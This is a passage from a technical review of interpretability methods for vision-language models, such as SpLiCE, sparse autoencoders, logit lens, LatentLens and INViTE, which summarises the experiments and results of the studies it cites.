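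However, the rebuilt vectors were not very similar to the originals, and their cosine similarity was often about the same as with a vocabulary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing information is non-semantic, such as camera orientation and lighting. The vocabulary may also lack words for some of the content. ImageNet contains many animals that are hard to describe in two words, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the category names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly. The classification results therefore show that a list keeps most of the information CLIP needs to tell the categories apart, but they don't show that the list is complete.

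A concept can also be missing from the list because another word covers it. Most concepts that SpLiCE selects are nouns, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that "lemon" may stand in for both "yellow" and "fruit". So a list without "yellow" is weak evidence that the embedding lacks information about colour.

### Finding and removing biases with SpLiCE

Averaging the lists over a whole category can reveal biases in a dataset. In CIFAR100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for "woman". The only clothing concepts in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues then looked through the 600 pictures in the category "woman" and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

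A concept on the list can reflect either something visible in the picture or an association in the model's weights, and a person has to check the picture to tell which. For example, "doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's category "kimono", although all the pictures showed real people. CLIP may have learned to associate kimonos with dolls from its training data.

Bhalla and colleagues also edited the lists. In photographs of celebrities, setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered the accuracy of detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, and the accuracy of classifying gender only from 97% to 96%. On Waterbirds, removing "bamboo", "forest" and similar concepts raised accuracy on waterbirds in front of land from 48% to 60%. These results support the labels, because removing a word mostly affected the property it names. But the classifiers used SpLiCE's lists or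 vectors rebuilt from them, so the experiments don't show how much a classifier using CLIP's original vectors would rely on the same concepts.

SpLiCE describes only the encoder's final output vector, so unlike TextSpan, it can't show which layer or head contributed "clock". It also can't be applied unchanged to an earlier layer, because CLIP's training matched only final vectors with texts.

In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) criticise SpLiCE for solving a separate problem for each picture and for aiming at an exact reconstruction, which the modality gap makes impossible. Their method, GRACE, learns one rule for all pictures. It compares a picture with every concept in the vocabulary, and a small network then lowers the scores of irrelevant concepts. The weighted sums of concepts only have to preserve how similar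 the pictures are to each other, and each sum has to be closer to its own picture's vector than to those of other pictures. Peirone and colleagues report a 10.6% improvement in agreement with human perception on one benchmark. Like SpLiCE, GRACE describes the encoder's output.

### CoX-LMM: a dictionary for one word

To describe embeddings inside a VLM, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, learned the concepts from the embeddings themselves. They mainly studied DePALM, a captioning model that combines CLIP's image encoder with the language model OPT-6.7B. Their method, CoX-LMM, builds a separate dictionary for each word of interest. For "dog", it works as follows:

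1. Collect pictures for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain "dog". The training set had 3,693 of them.
2. For each picture, record the embedding at the position where the model outputs "dog". Parekh and colleagues mostly used layer 31, the last one before the unembedding matrix.
3. Place these embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix Z, and approximate Z as the product of two smaller matrices, U and V.

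The 20 columns of U are the concepts, and each column of V contains their weights for one picture. The algorithm, called Semi-NMF, solves

minimise ‖Z − UV‖² + λ · (sum of the weights in V), with no weight below 0

This resembles SpLiCE's problem, except that the algorithm chooses the concept directions as well as the weights. The directions therefore have no names at first. To describe each one, CoX-LMM multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and keeps the English words among the 15 highest-scoring tokens. It also selects the five pictures with the largest weights for that direction.

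The entries for "dog" include black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, dogs running or playing, and dogs together with cats. One entry is for hot dogs, so the model's embeddings distinguish the food from the animal even where the model outputs the same word for both.

For most entries, the words matched the five pictures better than random words did, according to CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a text fits a picture. Parekh and colleagues also took new pictures, found the strongest concept for each and scored its words against the picture:

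| Word | Random words | Simple dictionary | CoX-LMM | Human captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Bus | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Train | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Cat | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

CoX-LMM's scores are between a third and two thirds of the way from those of random words to those of human captions. The simple dictionary, which uses the embeddings with the largest norm as its concepts, scores about as well on two of the four words. The main advantage of learning the dictionary is that its entries are more varied. Two entries for "dog" share 9% of their words on average in CoX-LMM, compared with 37% in the simple dictionary. The scores also don't depend on using CLIP's image encoder, since they were similar when Parekh and colleagues replaced it with encoders trained on images alone.

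A more demanding test is whether an entry responds only to what its description names. Parekh and colleagues labelled 160 new pictures by hand and checked those with a high weight for a given entry. The description was correct for all the "hot dog" pictures, 93% of the "black dog" pictures, 76% of the "brown dog" pictures and 50% of the "bulldog" pictures. The bulldog figure was low because the entry also responded to toy dogs, which already appeared in its five top pictures. The brown dog entry sometimes responded to dark dogs, but neither its words nor its pictures revealed this.

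CoX-LMM locates information at one layer and one position, where the model outputs the chosen word. A "black" entry shows that the dog's colour is readable there, but Parekh and colleagues did not remove any entries to test whether the model uses them.

They also built a dictionary from the visual tokens for "dog" and found that several of its entries resembled those from the text position. They suggest that the model may form these concepts while processing the image and then transfer them to the word's position, since the visual tokens can't contain information from the caption.

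### Sparse autoencoders and how their features get names

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a much larger dictionary, usually from the embeddings of all tokens instead of those for one word. In a common design, it computes

features = TopK(ReLU(A · (x − b)))

reconstruction = D · features + b

Here x is the embedding, and training adjusts A, D and b to make the reconstruction as close to x as possible. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest. Each feature has its own column in D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. The autoencoder can have over 100,000 features, but only a few are active for any one embedding. Researchers hope this sparsity will lead each feature to represent a single concept.

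The training produces only numbered features, which must be named separately. One option is to match each feature's direction to the closest entry in a vocabulary, as DN-CBM, a method for CLIP, does according to Peirone and colleagues. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that DN-CBM learns its dictionary, while SpLiCE uses a fixed one.

Another option is to ask a larger multimodal model to describe each feature. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) fitted an autoencoder with 131,072 features to layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, allowing 256 to be active at a time. For each feature, they found the five pictures out of 46,684 that activated it most and blacked out every patch where the feature was inactive. They then asked a 72-billion-parameter VLM what the visible parts had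 in common, with the option to answer that it found no common pattern.

To check the explanations, Zhang and colleagues gave a shortened version of each to a program that outlines objects in pictures. The overlap between these outlines and the patches that activated the feature averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.005 for random pictures. That is far above chance but still low, although some explanations seemed right even where the overlap was poor. GPT-4o judged 89% of the explanations it checked to be consistent with the activated regions. Human experts, who checked a smaller sample, accepted 75%.

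Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, argue that blacking out patches removes too much context. They used the same VLM and autoencoder but also gave the explaining model each picture's question and answer. When CLIP scored the matches, 79% of the explanations were among the five that best matched their own feature's pictures, compared with 31% for the method of Zhang and colleagues.

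Some of this gain may come from explaining fewer features. Among the first 5,000, Lanza and colleagues found 602 visual or multimodal concepts, while the earlier method produced 1,391 visual ones. A smaller set might contain fewer difficult cases, and each explanation might have fewer competitors. In a second comparison, based on sorting the concepts into six broad categories, the two methods scored about the same.

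Lanza and colleagues also explained the features from text. They labelled 2,291 of the 5,000 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal, which leaves about two in five without a name. They counted a feature as multimodal if its visual and textual explanations had a similarity above 0.8 according to both CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN. A threshold of 0.7 would give 223 multimodal features, and 0.9 would give 23. The low number therefore depends partly on an arbitrary threshold and on how the explaining model words its answers.

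Autoencoders also make it fairly easy to ablate a single feature. A researcher sets it to zero at one token and measures how much the model's preference for one answer over another changes. Zhang and colleagues use gradients to approximate the effect of ablating each feature, for all features at once. They also fixed features at high values. LLaVA-NeXT normally answered that it had no feelings, but it expressed happiness when they raised the feature for "happy". Raising a feature shows only that it can influence the output.

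### Does a concept have one feature or two?

If a model represents "baseball" the same way for pictures and text, an autoencoder should have one feature that responds to both. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to the output embeddings of four models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2). Nearly all of the total activation came from features that responded almost only to images or almost only to text.

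To find out how the two sides connect, they calculated a Bridge Score for each pair of features:

Bridge Score = (how strongly the two are active together on matching images and captions) × (cosine similarity of their directions)

Pairs with high scores tend to have related meanings. For example, an image feature for surfboards is connected to a group of text features for related descriptions. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that such pairs link images and text even though each feature is specific to one or the other.

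Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues dispute this in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (2026). They added a small term to the training objective that rewards an autoencoder for activating the same features for a picture and its caption. The resulting autoencoders contained shared features that carried all the information that aligns images with text. Removing the features specific to images or text closed the modality gap without harming performance.

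With the additional term, the share of variance that the autoencoder reproduced fell from 86% to 84% for CLIP and stayed at 88% for SigLIP2. Two autoencoders can therefore reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well but lead to different conclusions about whether images and text share concepts. To support their version, Dhimoïla and colleagues tested both autoencoders on artificial data with known features. When shared features existed, their autoencoder matched 52% of the activation patterns and the standard one matched 29%. When the image and text versions of a concept had different directions, the two did equally well.

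*Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that real models represent the same concept in different directions for images and text. Lee and colleagues fitted separate autoencoders to image and text embeddings and matched features that were active on the same image-caption pairs. In CLIP, the two features for baseball had a cosine similarity of only 0.58. They also prove that a simplified autoencoder with enough features reconstructs embeddings most accurately when it gives the two directions separate features. So a split in the autoencoder can reflect a real difference in the model, and merging the two features makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

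Other researchers build the autoencoder with one set of concepts for both images and text, but let each concept have a different direction in each. *VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this with separate decoders for images and text, and each feature represents a concept through similar images and texts. Shen and colleagues used it on CLIP and LLaVA to improve classification and reduce hallucinations. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) instead constrains the visual side during training, which makes features more consistent between images and text.

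The disagreement matters for locating knowledge. If "baseball" has one direction for images and another for text, removing the image direction could leave the text direction intact. An experimenter who knew of only one might wrongly conclude that the model had lost the concept or never relied on it.

### Comparing layers

A dictionary or autoencoder describes only one layer, so researchers have to fit a new one for each layer they want to compare. Zhang and colleagues did this for layers 8, 25 and 32 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For 100 features, the overlap between explanations and activated patches was 0.30, 0.31 and 0.40, respectively. *Line of Sight* (2025) also studied LLaVA-NeXT and found that human raters were more likely to describe features from later layers as multimodal.

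These trends compare groups of features and don't trace one concept through the network. Feature 500 at layer 8 has no particular relation to feature 500 at layer 25, so to trace a concept, researchers would first have to match features across layers, for example by checking which ones are active on the same inputs.

Even two autoencoders trained on the same layer may learn different features. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five on the same SigLIP2 embeddings from different random starting points, the average similarity between their features was 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most active of the 4,096 features, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation. The stable features represented common things such as "red" or "two women", while many of the unstable ones represented rare things such as yaks. A feature for one particular clock tower would probably be among the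 rare ones, so its absence at some layer could be due to chance in training.

The naming method can also create apparent differences between layers. Parekh and colleagues repeated CoX-LMM at every layer and found that in early layers the words fitted the pictures no better than random words. The fit improved noticeably between layers 20 and 25, which they interpret as the point where the embeddings start to acquire a multimodal structure. But the concepts already separated the pictures well in earlier layers, and only the words were wrong. The unembedding matrix is designed to decode the final layer, so it may fail to decode earlier embeddings that already contain the concept. Parekh and colleagues mention the tuned lens, which adjusts for differences between layers, as a possible way to get better words.

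## Matching visual tokens to words and sentences

CoX-LMM names its concepts by multiplying them by the unembedding matrix. Applying the same step to a single visual token requires no dictionary and is called the logit lens. Like any lens, it compares the embedding with a set of reference vectors, so the result depends partly on which vectors are used. Researchers who chose different reference vectors have reached different conclusions about how many visual tokens have a readable meaning and at which layer it appears.

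### The common form of a lens

Krojer and colleagues show that the usual lenses follow the same procedure. Let h be the embedding of a visual token at some layer, and let every candidate description have a reference vector r. A lens works in three steps:

1. Calculate a score f(h, r) for every candidate, where f measures similarity.
2. Select the k candidates with the highest scores.
3. Return their descriptions.

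| Lens | Descriptions | Reference vectors | Similarity measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Vocabulary tokens | Unembedding matrix | Dot product |
| Embedding lens | Vocabulary tokens | Input word embeddings | Cosine similarity |
| LatentLens | Words within sentences | The language model's embeddings of those words, at several layers | Cosine similarity |

The similarity measure alone can change the result, because dot products favour long reference vectors and cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose h is (2, 1), the vector for "clock" is (1, 0.5) and the vector for "the" is (3, 0). The dot products are 2.5 for "clock" and 6 for "the", so a lens that uses dot products returns "the". The cosine similarities are 1 and 0.89, so a lens that uses cosine similarity returns "clock".

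The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens for text-only models in 2020. At a text position, it shows roughly which token the model would output if it skipped the remaining layers. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

Two studies from 2024 found that the logit lens, when applied to visual tokens, often returned words for the objects in a picture. It is less obvious why the lens should work on these tokens than on text tokens, because a VLM outputs nothing at their positions and its training doesn't score what it would predict there.

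### Placing objects with the logit lens

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, first tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B needs the visual tokens at an object's position to identify it, or relies on register tokens. Register tokens are background patches with unusually large vectors that seem to carry information about the whole image.

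The researchers used photographs from COCO, a dataset with labelled objects. In each photograph, the target object was small and appeared only once. They kept a photograph only if LLaVA identified the object in the original but not when noise covered it. This excluded cases where the model could guess the object from the rest of the scene.

They replaced selected visual tokens at the input to the language model with the average visual token from 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They asked LLaVA to describe the picture or to say whether the object was in it. For a separate set of 100 pictures, they asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong. The gradient-based tokens are those most important for answering "Yes", according to an attribution method.

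| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent patches | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Gradient-based | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Most of the information about an object seems to be at its location in the picture, but some is in neighbouring patches. Replacing only the object's own tokens had less than half the effect of replacing them together with the adjacent tokens.

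Neo and colleagues' LLaVA-1.5 results for descriptions and yes/no questions may come from very few of the 4,318 photographs in their dataset, because every percentage they report for these two tests corresponds to a whole number out of 39 or 41. However, a second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed even larger effects of 83%, 86% and 96% when they replaced the object and adjacent patches. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on three VLMs and also found that the essential information was within the object's boundaries.

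Neo and colleagues then applied the logit lens to 170 pictures with larger objects. At the layer that worked best for each picture, the top token was the correct category for an average of 23.7% of the object's patches. This layer was usually late, averaging 25.7 out of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the top token was correct for an average of only 6.5% of patches, at an average layer of 25.1 out of 29.

These percentages underestimate how often the lens returns a sensible token, because many of the tokens were more specific than the category. For a patterned sweater, the tokens included "diam" (probably the start of "diamond") and "cross".

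Some readings had no apparent connection to what the model did. In a picture of apples, the lens returned numbers at background patches, possibly a count of the apples. Ablating the tokens at these patches did not change LLaVA's description, and the lens still returned the numbers. Neo and colleagues suggest that the numbers may be an artefact of the language model's processing.

To find out in which layers the model retrieves information about an object, they blocked attention from the object and adjacent patches to the final position, where the model produces its answer. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 had no effect on the open questions. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of its original level, and blocking it in every layer reduced it to 67%. Replacing the same tokens had left only 13% of the answers correct, so information about the object must also reach the answer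 indirectly, perhaps through the question's token positions.

Both experiments show that LLaVA uses the visual tokens at the object's location. But replacing a token removes all the information in it, so the experiments don't show that LLaVA uses the particular direction that the lens decodes as "sweater".

### Detecting and removing hallucinated objects

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the logit lens to detect objects that a VLM mentions but that are not in the picture. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B. For an object o, they calculated an "internal confidence":

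c(o) = highest probability of o over all layers and all visual tokens

They applied the logit lens to each visual token to get a probability distribution over the vocabulary. If an object's name consisted of several tokens, they used the highest probability among them, which can cause errors when one of those tokens also occurs in other words.

Objects that were in a picture tended to have a higher internal confidence than absent ones. Jiang and colleagues used this to separate real from hallucinated objects in captions for 5,000 COCO pictures. Internal confidence improved mean average precision (a measure of how well a ranking separates two groups) by 22% for LLaVA and 47% for InstructBLIP, compared with the model's output probability for the word.

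They also tried to remove the hallucinations by editing the visual tokens. Their method, ProjectAway, passes the object's name through the language model as text and records an embedding t of its last token. It then changes every visual token h at one layer whose dot product with t is positive:

new h = h − α · (h · t / |t|²) · t

If h is (2, 1) and t is (1, 0), setting α to 1 gives (0, 1), which removes the part of h that points in the direction of t. Jiang and colleagues used 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA. These larger values reverse that part instead of only removing it. For example, 3.5 would change h to (−5, 1).

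The table shows how many hallucinated objects remained in captions for 500 pictures. Greedy decoding and beam search are standard ways of choosing caption words, and OPERA is an earlier method for reducing hallucinations. ProjectAway was combined with beam search. It edited only objects with low internal confidence and did not require information about which objects were really in the picture.

| Method | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
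|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 564 | 583 |
| Greedy decoding | 512 | 532 |
| OPERA | 472 | 462 |
| ProjectAway | 419 | 444 |

ProjectAway reduced hallucinations by 26% and 24% compared with beam search. The improvement over OPERA was 11% for InstructBLIP and only 4% for LLaVA.

The edit had much less effect on real objects. When Jiang and colleagues edited objects one at a time, 83% of the hallucinated objects disappeared from InstructBLIP's captions and 86% from LLaVA's, compared with 16% and 7% of the real ones. They conclude that hallucinated objects are more weakly represented in the visual tokens. The result also suggests that a model can recognise a real object without the direction that ProjectAway changes at that layer. Neo and colleagues removed real objects from 72% of LLaVA's descriptions by replacing whole tokens, although they used different pictures.

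The logit lens can also produce a heatmap of an object from the probabilities at each patch. On ImageNet pictures, LLaVA's heatmaps classified 76.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, about the same as the 75.6% for heatmaps from the attention heads of its CLIP encoder. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, report that these maps often fail for newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. To address this, they fine-tuned the model to give "cat" a high probability at patches inside a cat's bounding box and a low one elsewhere. The maps became sharper, but they describe the fine-tuned model, so they can't show where the original model represented the cat.

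### How LatentLens works

Logit and embedding lenses can return only vocabulary tokens, many of which are word fragments. They also use the same reference vectors at every layer, even though the format of embeddings changes between layers. Krojer and colleagues designed LatentLens to avoid both problems by comparing visual tokens with words in context.

They took about 2.99 million short descriptions of picture regions from the Visual Genome dataset, such as "multiple cows standing in a field". They ran each through the VLM's language model and saved its token embeddings at eight layers (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two of the last layers). To limit storage, they kept at most 20 embeddings per vocabulary token at each layer.

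LatentLens compares a visual token with all the saved embeddings and returns the descriptions with the highest cosine similarity. It searches every saved layer, so a visual token from layer 2 can match a word from layer 16. For a patch on a clock tower, the best match might be "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The language model has already combined information from the preceding words into this embedding, so it differs from the embedding of "clocks" in a description of a kitchen.

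The search takes about 29 milliseconds per picture. Processing the descriptions takes around two hours of GPU time for each language model, and the embeddings take up about 26 gigabytes.

### The judge and its scores

To compare the lenses, Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge. It received the picture with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, a close-up of this region, and the five best words from one lens. It could classify each word as concrete (visible in the region), abstract (related to it) or global (visible elsewhere in the picture). A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one of its five words fitted any of these categories.

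The researchers checked the judge by labelling 1,020 cases themselves. It agreed with them in 84.4% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Based on these numbers, they would have agreed by chance in about 51% of cases. Their actual agreement was substantial, but the developers of one of the lenses provided the human labels.

Averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers studied, the judge rated 68% of visual tokens as interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. The 15 VLMs were the nine combinations in which only the projector was trained and six finished models. For the nine combinations, LatentLens mostly scored between 60% and 85% at every layer. The logit lens scored below 25% in early layers but reached 60% to 80% in late layers of the models based on OLMo, one of the three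 language models.

Krojer and colleagues also tested the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the unembedding matrix. For the model with the best logit lens score, the correction lowered the average from 34% to 25%. In three models where the logit lens scored 7% to 11%, the tuned lens scored 6% to 9%. Adapting the embeddings to the output format doesn't seem to be enough for visual tokens.

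The criterion for an interpretable token is lenient, since one loosely related word in five is enough. Two additional experiments indicate how high a score could be without a good match. After the projector had trained on only 800 examples, the judge rated 12% of tokens as interpretable. Another model, trained only to say whether an object was in the top or bottom half of a picture, scored about 38%, but the words that passed were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A score of 68% is therefore well above what generic words achieved, while a score below 40% is much harder to interpret.

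LatentLens scored only 33% to 35% on two of the larger finished models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Krojer and colleagues leave the cause open. Size alone can't explain it, because LatentLens scored 78% on Molmo-72B. Among the smaller finished models, it scored 86% on Molmo-7B-D and 55% to 62% on Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

At least part of the drop may be due to the lens. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) repeated the LatentLens procedure on four models and compared it with the verbalization lens, which did as well as or better than LatentLens on all four and was especially helpful for LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The replication also found that some of the closest matches in LatentLens were blank tokens, mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, and had to skip these to get five usable words.

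Far fewer visual tokens are interpretable under a stricter criterion. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) used the embedding lens to check whether tokens inside an object's bounding box matched its exact label. About 2% matched at the input to the language model and about 10% after layer 7. If a lens matched a patch on a dog's ear to "fur", the patch would fail this test but pass the one used for LatentLens.

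Some visual tokens may contain no information to describe. Fan and colleagues found that about 40% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens contain no information specific to the picture. They call most of these dead tokens, which make up about 30% of all visual tokens. Removing the dead tokens raised the model's average score on a set of benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. The share of tokens that do contain picture-specific information, about 60%, is close to the share that LatentLens could interpret in this model, but nobody has shown that they are the same tokens.

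### How the descriptions depend on the corpus

LatentLens needs far fewer saved embeddings than Krojer and colleagues used to decide whether a visual token is interpretable. They tested random samples of the embeddings on three models:

| Share of embeddings | Interpretable visual tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

A larger corpus mainly makes the descriptions more precise. But LatentLens can only return what the corpus contains, and Krojer and colleagues warn that Visual Genome may work less well for scientific images or non-Western cultures. Visual Genome is also a poor source of facts. If no description in the corpus names a tower's architect, LatentLens can't return the name, even if the embedding contains it.

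In 50 cases where the judge had accepted the matching word, Krojer and colleagues found that the words before it in the sentence improved the description in 64%, made no difference in 28% and were misleading in 8%. The judge saw only the individual words, because full sentences led it to find connections that might not exist. The 68% therefore doesn't measure whether details in the full sentences are correct, such as whether the tower is made of stone or its clocks are gold.

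The corpus may also not contain the best possible description of a visual token. Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o write variations on the top descriptions for 20 visual tokens and kept those with the highest similarity. They found a closer match for 17 of the tokens. For example, replacing "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof" with "grand arched beige building" increased the similarity from 0.415 to 0.463.

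Retraining the same model from a different random starting point barely changed the share of interpretable tokens, but on average only 2.5 of the top five matching tokens for each patch stayed the same. The general meaning of a patch is more reliable than any particular word or sentence that LatentLens returns for it.

### When visual tokens start to resemble text

Several studies concluded that visual tokens acquire a meaning in language only in the later layers. Neo and colleagues, for example, found that the logit lens worked best in a late layer. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Visual tokens matched the autoencoders' features best from around layer 18 of 26, and the paper describes the tokens as misaligned before that. In October 2026, Veikherman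 and colleagues found that the logit lens identified objects at varying depths in LLaVA, which they considered consistent with meaning emerging in the middle to late layers.

LatentLens, however, found that most visual tokens were already interpretable at the input to the language model, where their closest matches were usually text embeddings from the middle layers. For OLMo with the image encoder SigLIP, most matches for the input visual tokens came from layer 8. For Qwen2 with SigLIP, the closest text embeddings were from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token came from. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six finished VLMs.

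A possible explanation is that a visual token already contains information about its surroundings when it enters the language model, because the image encoder has combined information from different patches. A word begins as an isolated embedding and needs several layers to take in its context. In the models where Krojer and colleagues trained only the projector, the similarity of text tokens to their own input embeddings often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while that of visual tokens often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers.

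Fan and colleagues provide independent evidence that early layers do little for visual tokens. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which visual tokens skip the first few layers of the language model. The average benchmark score was 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the original model.

These results weaken the claim that visual meaning first appears in late layers. As with CoX-LMM's words, the logit lens may do better in late layers only because the unembedding matrix is designed for the final one. The results with sparse autoencoders could have a similar cause. If a visual token in an early layer resembles text from a middle layer, features learned from early-layer text will describe it poorly.

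A model may use a visual token's meaning in later layers, even if that meaning is already readable in early ones. When Neo and colleagues blocked attention in LLaVA, the final position depended on the object's tokens mainly in the middle and late layers. The final position could be retrieving information that those tokens had contained since they entered the language model.

### When the logit lens returns the next word

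The lenses also differ on pictures of written words. Krojer and colleagues examined OLMo, paired with CLIP's image encoder, on a picture that contained text. At one visual token, LatentLens returned "couch", the word in the picture, but the logit lens returned "potato".

The logit lens uses a matrix that the model learned for predicting the next token. After the word "couch" in text, a good prediction is "potato", since "couch potato" is a common phrase. The language model seems to process the visual token for the written word in the same way, so the lens returns a likely continuation instead of the word itself.

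A researcher looking for visual content could wrongly conclude that the patch shows a potato. A researcher locating facts could make the same mistake. If a patch shows the word "Eiffel" on a sign and the logit lens returns "Tower", then "Tower" may come from the language model's knowledge of the phrase, so it would not show that the image encoder had recognised the tower. LatentLens avoids this problem by comparing the visual token with embeddings of words the language model has just read, not with directions for the words it would output next.

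Krojer and colleagues say they did not study whether LatentLens's interpretations affect a model's behaviour. Their captioning results suggest that a model can have interpretable visual tokens and still describe images poorly. Models with the image encoder DINOv2 had visual tokens about as interpretable as the others, but their captions averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for models with CLIP or SigLIP. A lens compares embeddings without running the rest of the model, whereas methods such as Decoder-as-a-Probe use the model's later layers to interpret them.

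## Reading visual tokens through the model's own later computation

The logit lens skips all the layers between an embedding and the model's output. Three other methods keep part of that later computation. INViTE passes an embedding through the remaining layers of CLIP's image encoder with attention between positions switched off. The verbalization lens uses the weights of selected attention heads in a VLM. Decoder-as-a-Probe replaces a VLM's whole language model with a linear approximation.

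All three methods use the network's existing weights instead of training a new decoder. But the more of the later computation a method includes, the harder it is to tell whether a word describes the embedding itself or what the later layers would compute from it.

### INViTE: one token without its neighbours

In *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) described patch embeddings from the earlier layers of CLIP's image encoder by converting them to the format of the class token's final embedding, which CLIP can compare with texts. The method is called INViTE, after the title of the paper's published version (2024).

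A layer of the encoder normally updates a token's embedding h in two steps:

a = h + attention output

new h = a + MLP(LN(a))

LN is a rescaling step. The attention output is a weighted average of "values" from all positions, and a linear map f computes each value from the embedding at that position. INViTE replaces this average with the token's own value:

a = h + f(LN(h))

new h = a + MLP(LN(a))

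INViTE applies modified equations to a visual token from the chosen layer to the last one, which is equivalent to the token giving all its attention to itself. It then searches a vocabulary for the text whose vector is most similar to the result. In a picture of cows in a field, tokens in one layer matched "black and white", "legs" and "grass", and a token in the next layer that drew on them matched a description of the cows.

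Chen and colleagues tested the descriptions on 3,297 pictures from VAW, a dataset in which people have marked objects and their attributes with boxes. When a token's best text matched one of these labels, the researchers covered the labelled object and measured how far the text fell in the token's ranking. It fell 40% to 120% further than when they covered random areas of the same total size. The descriptions therefore depend on the objects they name. But the test included only tokens whose text matched a label, so it doesn't show how often INViTE gives a wrong description.

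A second test used typographic attacks, in which a word printed on a picture causes CLIP to misclassify the picture. Chen and colleagues took 500 ImageNet pictures from 10 categories and printed the name of a wrong category on each. They then replaced every token whose INViTE description was "text", "letters" or similar with a vector of zeros. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

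| Tokens replaced | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 54.0% |
| Random | 99.4% | 51.8% |
| Described as text | 99.2% | 88.8% |
| Described as text, with added noise | 99.2% | 89.2% |

This is good evidence that INViTE found the tokens through which the printed word affected CLIP. In a similar experiment on satellite pictures of forests with the word "ocean" printed on them, the researchers replaced an average of only about half a token per layer, out of 50. This raised the share of attacked pictures that CLIP classified as forest from 1% to 98%, compared with 17% when they replaced random tokens.

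They also replaced the car tokens in satellite pictures of highways with aeroplane tokens from other pictures. CLIP then classified 73% of the highway pictures as airports, compared with 18% when they replaced random tokens.

### Does an isolated token keep its meaning?

INViTE relies on the assumption that a token keeps its meaning when it no longer exchanges information with other tokens. Chen and colleagues argue that an operation on a single token can't add information to it. This is true of information about the picture, but the MLPs that process the token also contain learned associations. If an MLP in layer 10 links a certain pattern of stonework to a famous tower, INViTE could return the tower's name for a token from layer 5, even though the link is in layer 10.

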